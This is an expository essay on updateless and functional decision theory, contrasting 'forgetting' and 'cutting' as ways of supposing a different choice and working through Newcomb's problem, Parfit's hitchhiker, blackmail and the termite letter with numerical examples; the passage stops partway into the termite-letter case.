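# Forgetting and cutting in updateless decision theory: two ways to ask "what if my algorithm chose otherwise?"

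## Four ways to suppose a different choice

Updateless decision theory is a family of views about rational choice in which an agent judges its options from a standpoint that leaves out some of the information it has. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed the first version in 2009. The puzzles behind it all involve a predictor who works out what an agent will do and acts on that prediction before the agent chooses. The agent can therefore know facts that depend on its decision before it decides. It then has trouble asking what would happen if it chose otherwise, because some of what it knows might not be true if it did.

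*Operationalizing FDT* (Vivek Hebbar, 2026) sorts the ways to suppose a different choice by two operations. The agent can forget the facts that depend on its choice, and it can cut the choice off from whatever determines it. It can do both, either one, or neither, which gives four ways. Hebbar finds a good reason to forget but leaves open whether the agent should also cut. A single example can introduce the concepts needed to state that question exactly.

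### Newcomb's problem

To compare acts, an agent multiplies how good each possible outcome would be by how probable that outcome is if it performs the act. It adds up the products for each act and picks the act with the highest total. Most decision theorists accept this method but disagree about what "if it performs the act" means. The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that exposed this disagreement, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

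An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted one-boxing and nothing if she predicted two-boxing.

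| | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column. But nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who two-boxes gets only $1,000.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) directs the agent to choose the act that would be the best news, given everything it knows. The agent *conditions* on each act: it supposes the act true and revises every other probability by the ordinary rule, P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A). Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write this as

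`EDT(P, x) = argmax_a E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)`

where P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for what it has observed, V for the value of the outcome and E for expectation; "argmax" picks out the act *a* for which the expectation is largest. In Newcomb's problem the agent has observed nothing that bears on box B. Given one-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 at this step, which is a slip.) Given two-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.01, and the total is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So the EDT agent one-boxes. One wrinkle will matter later. The rule divides by P(A), so an agent that is already certain it will two-box cannot condition on one-boxing at all.

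### Graphs and the do-operator

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act with the best physical effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. To do this, the agent needs a graph as well as probabilities. A graph has a node for each fact and an arrow from each node to the nodes that depend on it directly, and the arrows never form a loop. If arrows lead from one fact to another, the first is *upstream* of the second and the second is *downstream* of the first. In a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to the act and the prediction, from the prediction to the contents of box B, and from the act and the contents to the payoff.

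Conditioning passes evidence along arrows in either direction. The fact that the agent one-boxes is evidence about its predisposition, which is evidence about the prediction, and therefore about what is in the box. A path like this one, which leaves the act against the direction of an arrow, is called a *back-door path*, and the EDT agent's $990,000 depends on it.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised an operator that closes such paths. As Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines it, do(x) deletes from the model whatever normally determines X, puts the constant x in its place, and leaves the rest of the model alone. On the graph, this means erasing the arrows into X and then setting its value. There is an equally simple description in terms of probabilities. Without any intervention, the probability of a complete state of affairs is a product with one factor for each node,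 namely the probability of that node given the nodes with arrows into it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, explain that intervening removes the factor for the node in question and keeps all the others:

`P(everything else | do(X = x)) = product of P(node | its parents), over every node except X`

Yudkowsky and Soares build CDT from this operator:

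`CDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)`

with G for the graph. With the arrow from predisposition to act gone, supposing one act or the other leaves the probability that box B is full at some fixed number p. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p may be. So the CDT agent two-boxes, the predictor foresees it, and the agent usually leaves with $1,000. Defenders of CDT reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They can even grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that a rational person should cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, and still hold that two-boxing is the rational act once the boxes are on the table.

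Functional decision theory (FDT) changes what the agent takes itself to be choosing. It chooses the output of its decision algorithm that would have the best results wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares, who developed the theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither display causes the other. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had already complained that CDT neglects such links: a CDT agent varies its act while holding fixed things that logic ties to it. The FDT agent therefore uses a *logical causal graph*, in which some nodes stand for mathematical facts. One of these is the *action node*, the output of its own algorithm, with arrows to its act and to the prediction.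 The formula is

`FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))`

The quotation marks show that the inner expression is the name of a node (Yudkowsky and Soares use underlining for this). Setting the node to "one-box" makes the agent take one box and makes box B full with probability 0.99. Setting it to "two-box" makes box B full with probability 0.01. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000. The FDT agent therefore one-boxes, as the EDT agent did, but it calculates the payoffs by intervening on a node.

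The formulas for EDT and CDT condition on the observation x, which appears to the right of the bar. In the formula for FDT, x appears only in the name of the node, where it determines which output the agent is choosing. This is a strong form of being *updateless*, which in general means judging a choice, or a whole policy, without using some of the information the agent now has. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines FDT this way. Its FDT agent maximizes expected utility under an intervention on its decision rule, the mapping from what it sees to what it does, and conditions on no observations.

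### Where the two definitions come apart

None of this matters in the original problem, because box B is opaque. In a variant, box B is transparent, and the predictor fills it only if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. The agent sees a million dollars in it.

EDT and CDT agents both two-box here. They know that the box is full, so they compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. The FDT agent one-boxes because it still compares about $990,000 with about $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this difference to the FDT agent not conditioning on the observation that the box is full, rather than to the logical node, since an updateless version of CDT would also one-box in their model.

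Hebbar asks what an agent has to do to a logical causal graph to get this result, and finds that the usual account of the do-operator covers two different procedures:

- *Cut, then condition.* Erase the arrows into the action node, then condition on the action.
- *Cut, forget, then condition.* Erase the arrows into the action node, drop what you have learned about everything downstream of it, then condition on the action.

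Forgetting and cutting give the same answer when only physical causation is considered. Everything a physical act causes lies in the future, which the agent cannot have observed, so the agent has nothing to forget.

Logical facts don't happen at a particular time, so "my algorithm one-boxes" can be upstream of "box B is full" even when the agent already sees the full box as it deliberates. Suppose the agent cuts and then conditions. It imagines its algorithm two-boxing, keeps its knowledge that the box is full, and concludes that the predictor made one of her rare mistakes, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. If the agent first forgets what it saw and then imagines its algorithm two-boxing, it concludes that the box is probably empty, and one-boxing comes out well ahead.

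The ambiguity was already in the original paper, where Yudkowsky and Soares describe do(ACT = one-box) in two ways. In the first, the agent severs the correlation between its act and its predisposition, then performs a normal Bayesian update. In the second, it resets the act and everything the act causally affects, and holds everything else fixed. The two methods give the same result for a physical act. They give different results for a logical node whose effects the agent can see, because a normal update keeps the observation of the full box and a reset overwrites it.

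Once forgetting is a separate step, an agent could also forget without cutting. That makes four options:

| | Keep what you know about downstream facts | Forget it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cut the arrows into the action node** | Cut only (option 1) | Cut and forget (option 2) |
| **Leave them in place** | Plain conditioning, which is EDT (option 3) | Forget only (option 4) |

The numbers are Hebbar's, and the rest of this report uses the names. With the transparent boxes, an agent takes both if it uses "cut only" or "plain conditioning", and takes one if it uses "cut and forget" or "forget only". The four options divide the same way in Hebbar's own example, Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a rescued traveller decides whether to pay a driver who foresaw the decision.

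In the right-hand column, the agent forgets only what it has learned about facts downstream of its choice, rather than every observation. This requires no earlier promise, and Hebbar distinguishes it from "commitment-style" updatelessness, in which an agent sticks to the policy it would have wanted to commit to at some earlier time. An agent that uses plain conditioning could one-box in front of a full box by following such a policy, but its way of comparing acts would not lead it to do so.

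So the dispute is between "cut and forget" and "forget only", which differ only in whether the agent also erases the arrows into the action node. Hebbar's best-guess formulation of FDT includes the cut, with a footnote inviting readers to leave it out if they prefer.

### An older disagreement about conditioning

This debate began well before Hebbar's table. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes a logical sentence and gives the probabilities for a scenario in which that sentence is true. They did not know how to define one, so they borrowed Pearl's do-operator and required someone to supply the graph. They write in their ninth footnote that some functional decision theorists hope instead to learn how to condition a probability distribution on logical facts. That would give an evidential version of FDT, in which the agent maximizes E(V | "my algorithm outputs *a*") without performing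 surgery on a graph.

The footnote also gives the obstacle, which is that nobody then had a formal definition of conditional probability that worked with false logical sentences. What an algorithm outputs on a given input is a mathematical fact, so "my algorithm outputs *a*" is necessarily false for every act *a* except the one the agent will choose. This is the problem of dividing by P(A) again, in a worse form. Cutting does not remove the difficulty. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares concede that every formulation of FDT they know of needs counterfactuals with logically impossible antecedents. An agent that cuts gets these counterfactuals from its graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to work out such a graph is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Some philosophers reject the theory altogether. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018),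 Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, explains why he thinks the theory is wrong.

Dai favored conditioning, according to second-hand evidence in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between MIRI researchers and two philosophers at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted. Bensinger quotes Soares's recollection that Dai did not endorse using causal graphs to reason about logical impossibilities, and wanted something like evidential conditioning under logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical facts the agent has not worked out). Soares recalls this as one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper. Bensinger adds that the paper was meant to stay neutral between counterfactuals and conditionals, and used counterfactuals because they seemed easier to explain to philosophers. If so, "FDT"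 never settled the choice between "cut and forget" and "forget only", though its formula may suggest it did.

In the same conversation the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant lays out the possibilities as a cube with three axes:

- whether the agent thinks of itself as an algorithm or as a physical object;
- whether it evaluates options in the manner of CDT or of EDT;
- whether it is updateless or "updateful", meaning that it uses everything it has learned.

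This gives eight theories. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) uses the grid and compares two of them, "updateless causal" and "updateless evidential" decision theory, both for agents that identify with their algorithms. "Cut and forget" and "forget only" correspond roughly to these two theories, respectively. The match is inexact because Hebbar's forgetting is selective.

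Garrabrant reports that people around MIRI broadly agree about the algorithm axis and the updateless axis but disagree about CDT versus EDT. He partly believes that the updateless evidential corner is right for an ideal reasoner, and that the structure of CDT may help a less than ideal one. His colleague Abram Demski gives a different argument for conditioning in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). If an agent's expectations under a counterfactual differ from its expectations conditional on the act, Demski can construct a set of bets that the agent will accept and is sure to lose. He still considers Troll Bridge, a problem case for EDT, a real worry.

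### When cutting can make a difference

Pearl's theory of interventions already contains a test for when erasing the arrows changes anything. Guido Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, gives the plain version: if some set of variables blocks every back-door path from X to Y, then, given those variables, "doing" X is the same as "seeing" X. Write *w* for what the agent still knows after forgetting. The relevant case of Pearl's second rule is then

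`P(y | do(a), w) = P(y | a, w)`

whenever *a* and *y* are independent given *w* in the graph that results from deleting the arrows *out of* the action node. Deleting those arrows removes the action's own influence and leaves only the back-door connections. If no information gets through, cutting them is idle.

An agent that cuts and forgets uses the left side of that equation, while one that only forgets uses the right side, with the same *w*. So the two can choose differently only if something upstream of the action is also linked, by a path that the agent's knowledge has not *screened off*, to an outcome that matters. A known fact screens off two others from each other if, given that fact, learning either one gives no further information about the other.

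In the causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the predisposition is upstream of the act and has a link to the box, and the agent does not know its predisposition. The path between the act and the box is therefore open, which is why EDT and CDT agents choose differently. If the agent instead knows its predisposition, and the predisposition makes one act very likely without guaranteeing it, the act gives no further evidence about the box, so an EDT agent two-boxes as a CDT agent does. In the logical graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw, nothing is upstream of the action node, so there are no arrows to erase, and "cut and forget" and "forget only" both lead to one-boxing.

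The two methods can recommend different choices if the predictor works differently. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* raises the possibility that she is a very good psychologist who does not simulate the agent exactly, and suggests that an updateless agent relying on logical counterfactuals might then two-box. One way to draw this is to put a general fact about how such agents reason at the top, with one arrow to the action node and another to the prediction. An agent that cuts and forgets erases the arrow into the action node, finds the chance of a full box fixed at p, and takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. An agent that only forgets still treats its choice as evidence about the general fact, and so about the box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, this agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes one. With these payoffs, forgetting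 without cutting favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

If box B is transparent in this version, the agents no longer disagree, and both take two boxes. The contents depend on the general fact rather than on the algorithm's output, so they are no longer downstream of the action node. The forgetting step therefore doesn't remove the agent's knowledge of them, and knowing that the box is full screens off the general fact from the payoff.

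## Parfit's hitchhiker: why an agent might forget that it was rescued

An agent forgets only facts that depend on its choice. Testing whether it should forget therefore requires a case in which something it already has depends on what it is about to do. The philosopher Derek Parfit invented the case that Hebbar uses, and Yudkowsky and Soares added numbers to it.

An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She offers it a ride to the city if it agrees to give her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She cannot enforce this once they get there, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying, and she drives away from liars. Staying in the desert would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Suppose it cares about nothing else here, not even gratitude or its reputation. The agent is now at the cash machine in the city. Should it pay?

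The driver detects lies rather than predicting acts, but for an agent that knows itself this comes to the same thing. If it can work out in the desert that it will refuse in the city, it cannot honestly promise to pay. (An agent that was wrong about itself could promise sincerely, get the ride and then keep the money. Yudkowsky and Soares set this aside by assuming that the agent is smart enough to know what it would do.)

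### The four options at the cash machine

In the logical causal graph, the action node is "my algorithm pays on reaching the city". Arrows run from it to the driver's verdict, from the verdict to "I am in the city", and from there to the payoff. The action node also has an arrow to the payment, which lowers the payoff if the agent is in the city to make it. No arrows lead into the action node.

Because there are no arrows to erase, "cut only" and "plain conditioning" are the same calculation. The agent still knows that it is in the city. If it supposes that its algorithm pays, it concludes that the driver judged it correctly and that it loses $1,000. If it supposes that its algorithm refuses, it concludes that the driver made one of her rare mistakes and that it loses nothing. So it refuses. Agents of this kind can foresee in the desert that they will refuse, and the driver leaves them there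 99 times in 100.

This calculation works only if the driver can make mistakes. If she could not, the agent's presence in the city would prove that its algorithm pays. Refusing would then have probability zero, so the agent could not condition on it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation, an EDT agent ignores any act of probability zero, so it would pay, but only because it had no other act to consider.

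An agent that uses "cut and forget" or "forget only" first drops the knowledge that it is in the city. It has to drop a good deal more than that, because the ride, the water it has drunk since and the cash machine in front of it would all let it infer the rescue. It keeps what does not depend on its choice, such as the driver's offer and her accuracy. If she errs equally often in both directions, the two suppositions come out as follows:

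```
pay:     0.99 × −$1,000     + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990
refuse:  0.99 × −$1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0          = −$990,000
```

The agent pays. It would pay even if the driver were much worse at predicting, since paying is better whenever her accuracy is above about 50.03%. Both options that forget give these same figures, again because there is nothing to cut, so this problem gives no reason to prefer one of them to the other.

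The result depends on where the arrows run. If the driver relied on a general trait that is only correlated with paying, such as a strict upbringing, the agent would refuse to pay under all four options, just as it two-boxed under all four with the transparent box and the psychologist.

### Forgetting by changing the node

Yudkowsky and Soares never mention a forgetting step, but their FDT agent still pays, because their formula never conditions on an observation. Arriving in the city only changes which node the agent intervenes on. In the desert, that node was its algorithm's output given what it saw there. In the city, it is the algorithm's output given the sight of the city.

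They carry out this calculation for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a variant they credit to Gary Drescher, and they regard the two problems as precisely equivalent. The full box corresponds to the ride, and the $1,000 left behind corresponds to the fare. Their graph contains two nodes for the agent's algorithm, one for its output on seeing box B full and one for its output on seeing it empty. The prediction determines what the agent sees, and therefore which of the two controls its act. The agent sees a full box, so it intervenes on the first node. Write *q* for the probability that it takes both boxes on seeing B empty:

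```
one-box on seeing full:  0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
two-box on seeing full:  0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q
```

(Yudkowsky and Soares print the $10,010 as "$110,00".) In the first line, the predictor has a 1% chance of wrongly expecting two-boxing, in which case the agent finds B empty and the choice at the other node applies. In the second, she correctly expects two-boxing 99% of the time, so B is usually empty. One-boxing does better for any *q*.

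Their notation doesn't match this arithmetic. They write the quantity to maximize with "OBS = full" next to the intervention, as if the agent still conditioned on what it sees, which is "cut only" in Hebbar's vocabulary. If the agent did condition on this, an empty box would have probability zero, the two totals would be $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and the agent would take both boxes. The arithmetic instead follows their general formula for FDT, which has no such term and so matches Hebbar's "cut and forget".

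Yudkowsky and Soares explain how an agent looking at a million dollars can still give weight to the possibility of an empty box. The agent reasons that its current thoughts are the procedure it runs on seeing a full box. The predictor has certainly examined that procedure, but the agent's body may not be running it. If the procedure outputs "two-box", the agent will probably see an empty box, in which case its body never runs the procedure.

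Changing the node removes every observation from the condition, whereas Hebbar's agent forgets only the observations that depend on its choice. It still remembers, for example, a digit of π on which a predictor has already bet.

### The rescue has already happened

Schwarz thinks that an agent in this position should use what it knows. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he considers the victim of a blackmailer and objects that FDT has the victim weigh the chance of never having received the threat, though the victim can no longer choose that. Likewise, nothing the agent does at the cash machine can put it back in the desert. In the comments below his post, Schwarz says that the circumstances that led to a choice are generally irrelevant to which option is right.

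Schwarz also objects to how FDT assigns values to acts. Supposing "my algorithm refuses" mostly means supposing that the agent is still in the desert, where nobody is asking it for the fare. The entire $990,000 in the calculation above comes from that situation. FDT can therefore give an act a lower value because of situations in which the agent doesn't perform it. Schwarz would like FDT's defenders to stop describing this as what would happen *if the agent refused* and to say plainly that they are supposing something about FDT's output.

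Yudkowsky and Soares give three replies in discussing the transparent boxes. CDT and EDT agents would both commit to one-boxing if they knew about the problem in advance, and if it is rational to commit to an act, it should be rational to behave as though one had. Behaving this way also avoids the need for the foresight, and sometimes the money, that real commitments require.

They then appeal to the value of information. Economists usually hold that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. But an EDT agent that can see into the boxes takes both and expects about $11,000. If it were blindfolded, it would face the ordinary Newcomb's problem, take one box and expect $990,000. It should therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold, which an agent that forgets what it sees would not need.

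Their last argument is that agents who pay do better on average, and they say that this one gives the other two their force. But the average depends on whom one counts:

| | Average loss among agents who reach the city | Average loss among all agents the driver finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents who pay | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Agents who refuse | $0 | $990,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares judge agents by the right-hand column. Schwarz doesn't dispute that selfish FDT agents often do better by that measure, but he thinks the left-hand column is the better test, because it shows how agents fare in a given decision problem, however they came to face it. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one. I think either side would find that hard to prove, since choosing a column already means taking a side in the original disagreement.

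An average also depends on which problems the agent faces. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon fills the opaque box only for agents who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, but agents disposed to one-box in the original get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in some other problem. Schwarz thinks it is no more unfair than Newcomb's original problem.

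One reader replied to Schwarz that people constantly decide whom to trust by judging character, while vengeful demons are rare. The hitchhiker case supports that reader, because the driver's motive is understandable. As the online entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out, she doesn't want to chase her passenger through the small claims court. Schwarz answers that real people also care about integrity and about each other. A CDT agent that hated cheating its rescuer would pay, and would get its ride, without forgetting anything. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suspect that moral feeling is one reason some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes.

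In Schwarz's own counterexample, Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against children, the man would probably never have been born, so FDT advises him to have them. In Hebbar's terms, the man's existence is downstream of his action node, so he forgets that he exists and accepts a miserable life to make his existence likely. A commenter objected that the father's existence did not depend on the choice in the same way, so the father would have decided against children. Schwarz replied that the son needs only a reason to believe that the two choices were alike.

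### Paying because of a commitment

Many people who would pay the driver have a simpler explanation. They think the agent should keep to a plan it was wise to make. Schwarz heard a version of this reasoning in an undergraduate class. After some discussion, many of the students who one-boxed turned out to favor one-boxing with transparent boxes as well, which EDT does not recommend. They argued that committing to one-boxing makes the million likely.

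Schwarz accepts that an agent should bind itself if it can do so before the prediction. But he denies that it later *decides* to one-box, because binding itself has turned its future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. On this view, the hitchhiker may have been right to become someone who pays, and may hand over the $1,000, even if paying is not the rational choice at the cash machine.

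Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* extends this to problems that nobody foresaw. (LessWrong is the web forum where much of the work on updatelessness appeared.) Schmied proposes a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent that has made this commitment regards paying at the cash machine as a waste of $1,000 and pays anyway. Schmied argues that this yields the same recommendations as FDT without the claim that they are rational. He ultimately does not prefer this framing, because he thinks the metaphysical questions are unavoidable.

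The recommendations remain hard to accept in a case that Schmied adapts from the philosopher William MacAskill. The agent must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover its living room in glitter that takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box is transparent and contains a live bomb. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because he expected the agent to take the right-hand box if it saw a bomb in the left, and he errs once in a trillion trillion times. An agent that forgets the bomb compares certain cleaning with a minute chance of burning to death, so it takes the left-hand box and burns. Cutting makes no difference here either, so the case counts against both of the options that involve forgetting. An agent that has made the great commitment also takes the left-hand box, but Schmied can at least describe it as honouring its past self's commitment, rather than as judging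 that its best act is to set off a bomb it can see.

Hebbar doesn't choose between the two explanations for paying at the cash machine. One is that paying is correct because of the logical counterfactual, and the other is that one should pay only because of a commitment or a standing policy of updatelessness. Hebbar does think that a decision theory should give the right answer for the right reason, so the question matters even where the verdicts agree. Hebbar is less neutral about a related case, the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. A CDT agent could commit in advance to cooperating, but in Hebbar's view that is not the true reason to cooperate, and it would not be sensible to defect merely for lack of an earlier commitment. Someone could make the same argument about paying the driver, though Hebbar doesn't.

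Much of the case for forgetting depends on whether a commitment is the only good reason to pay. If it is, an agent can compare acts by plain conditioning and honor its commitments without ever forgetting that it is in the city.

### An agent that never committed

The two explanations predict different behavior for an agent that had no chance to commit. Suppose the driver found it unconscious, predicted from a brain scan what it would do in the city, and explained everything on arrival. An agent that forgets it was rescued still pays, but an agent that pays only to honor a commitment has no reason to, because it never made one.

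*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* examines why someone who was not updateless from the start might act as updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends, especially an agent "born into" a problem in this way. Its main example is a different problem, but the four motivations also apply to the hitchhiker.

The first is commitment, which does not cover the unconscious passenger. What it covers also depends on the theory the agent held when it committed. An agent might adopt its new policy after the driver has made her prediction but before learning the result. If it started with CDT, the policy does not cover her, because adopting it cannot have caused her prediction. An agent that started with EDT can adopt a policy that does cover her, because adopting it is evidence of what she predicted. Schmied thinks such gaps hardly matter for human beings, because nobody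 has predicted them closely enough for the date of their commitment to make a difference.

An agent might instead care about what happens in other worlds. It is already safe in the city, but if the driver judges the same algorithm in other worlds, paying gives it evidence that she rescues more of its counterparts. This can give an agent born into the problem a reason to pay, provided it thinks such worlds are likely enough to exist. An orthodox CDT agent gets no such reason, because its payment has no effect on those counterparts.

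The third motivation is that the agent may be unsure whether it is the real traveler. A predictor might work by simulating the agent, and the agent at the cash machine might be the simulation. Its payment would then cause the real traveler's rescue. Even a CDT agent can accept this as a reason to pay, if the simulated agent cares what happens to the real one. The strength of this reason depends on how the driver makes her prediction. If she merely spots lies, her passenger has little reason to suspect that it is a simulation. A LessWrong user made a similar point against Schwarz, arguing that the blackmail victim might be merely hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could change that.

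Finally, someone might become updateless because every alternative looks worse. According to the post, this argument is strong mainly because other theories have trouble with anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that one exists and observes what one does. But an agent persuaded by this argument still has to choose the standpoint from which to judge its policies, and the post offers no settled way to do that. The hitchhiker might judge from the moment before the driver's verdict, or from a point before it knew anything about drivers and deserts. Hebbar's selective forgetting is more definite, but the agent can apply it only once it knows which way the arrows point.

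## Threats and the termite letter: messages that depend on the reader's policy

The driver in the desert helps only the people she predicts will pay her. A blackmailer can likewise threaten only the people she predicts will give in. The message that reaches the agent then depends on the agent's policy, so an agent that forgets everything that depends on its choice has to forget that someone is threatening it.

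### Threats aimed at people who pay

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with information that would incriminate both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent within 24 hours can stop it. She wants the money but not the exposure, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The agent has just received notice that the program is running.

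EDT and CDT agents pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this, so she can safely threaten them. Before any threat arrived, both kinds of agent would have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse. The FDT agent refuses because it compares two outputs of its algorithm. If the output is "pay", it gets threatened and loses $1,000, whereas if the output is "refuse", a blackmailer who can predict this never threatens it.

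A blackmailer who never errs never threatens a refuser, so this version can't show what refusing costs. Suppose instead that she is 99% accurate, erring equally often in both directions, that she demands $1,000, and that refusing leads to $50,000 of harm. In the logical causal graph, arrows run from the action node, "my algorithm pays on receiving the threat", to her prediction, and from there to the threat. An agent that uses "cut only" or "plain conditioning" still knows about the threat, so it compares $1,000 with $50,000 and pays. An agent that uses "cut and forget" or "forget only" drops the threat and considers how often each policy would bring one:

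```
pay:     0.99 × −$1,000  = −$990
refuse:  0.01 × −$50,000 = −$500
```

It refuses, which saves $490 on average. Nothing leads into the action node, so cutting is idle and the two options that forget agree.

The advantage of refusing shrinks as the harm grows. The two policies cost the same when

```
0.99 × demand = 0.01 × harm,  so  harm = 99 × demand
```

which is $99,000 here. Both options that forget refuse below that point and pay above it. For a blackmailer with accuracy *p*, the break-even ratio of harm to demand is *p* / (1 − *p*). So an agent that forgets is less stubborn than one might expect. With the $1,000,000 at stake in Yudkowsky and Soares's dilemma and a blackmailer who is 99% accurate, refusing would cost $10,000 on average and paying would cost $990, so the agent would pay.

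Yudkowsky and Soares work out their own version, in which the blackmailer can make mistakes. The blackmailer always threatens agents who would pay and mistakenly threatens refusers 0.09% of the time, so a policy of paying costs $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs $900 on average. The FDT agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, when it knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it and that it will lose the full $1,000,000. They add that it would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, which must be a slip for 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 on average.

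### Blackmailers who don't look

Forgetting doesn't protect the agent from a blackmailer who threatens everyone whose secrets she discovers, regardless of how they will respond. No arrow leads from the action node to the threat, so the agent has no reason to forget the threat and pays under all four options. Forgetting it anyway wouldn't change the answer, because a policy of refusing would bring as many threats as a policy of paying, and each refusal would cost fifty times as much as a payment.

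An agent may not know which kind of blackmailer it faces. Suppose that a fraction *u* of blackmailers threaten everyone and the rest predict with 99% accuracy. At the stakes above, paying costs $990 + $10*u* on average and refusing costs $500 + $49,500*u*, so refusing costs less only when *u* is below 1/101. If at least one blackmailer in a hundred threatens everyone, an agent that forgets will pay any blackmailer who threatens it.

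This seems to give blackmailers a good reason to stop predicting. But if a blackmailer stops because she has worked out that the agent pays people who don't predict, her threat still depends on the agent's policy. An agent that includes this dependence in its model forgets her threat too, and refuses. Its resistance to extortion therefore depends on how well it understands why she made the threat.

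### Refusing with the threat in hand

Schwarz objects to the refusal itself. *On Functional Decision Theory* imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing can't serve as a signal to future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay and calls FDT's advice insane.

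One commenter replied that an FDT agent pays if the blackmailer is fallible and the demand is small enough, and that one can use FDT to calculate how small it must be. Schwarz answered that an FDT agent would still refuse to pay even $1 to some possible blackmailer who is highly but not perfectly reliable.

They are both right, and the break-even ratio gives the accuracy she would need. The table below applies it to four cases, assuming that ruin costs $1,000,000 and that errors are equally likely in both directions. The first row is Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version of the blackmail problem, in which a researcher threatens a stock-trading AI with a computer virus that would cost them both at least $150 million.

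| | Demand | Harm | An agent that forgets refuses if accuracy is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer virus | $100 million | $150 million | 60% |
| Worked example | $1,000 | $50,000 | 98.04% |
| Incriminating program | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.90% |
| Schwarz's $1 demand | $1 | $1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

Refusing the $1 demand is cheaper on average only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million predictions. If she errs once in ten million, refusing costs 10 cents on average and paying costs about $1, so the policy of refusing saves 90 cents per blackmailer, but an agent who receives the threat and refuses faces ruin. As with the hitchhiker, whether this is a good bargain depends on which agents one averages over, and a more extreme example doesn't settle that.

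Schwarz's point about what agents care about also applies here. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than submit, so a blackmailer who knew this would rarely threaten it. But unlike forgetting, pride does not depend on which kind of blackmailer the agent faces, so the proud agent would also refuse one who threatens everyone, and would suffer the harm every time.

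### The termite letter

A sender can exploit an agent without threatening it. Soares and Fallenstein describe another stock-trading AI, which has heard rumors of a scandal at a company it has invested in. It thinks the chance of a scandal is 0.4%, and it would lose $150 million if there were one. A researcher known for honesty finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts how the AI would respond to a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI won't pay. The researcher explains all of this in the message.

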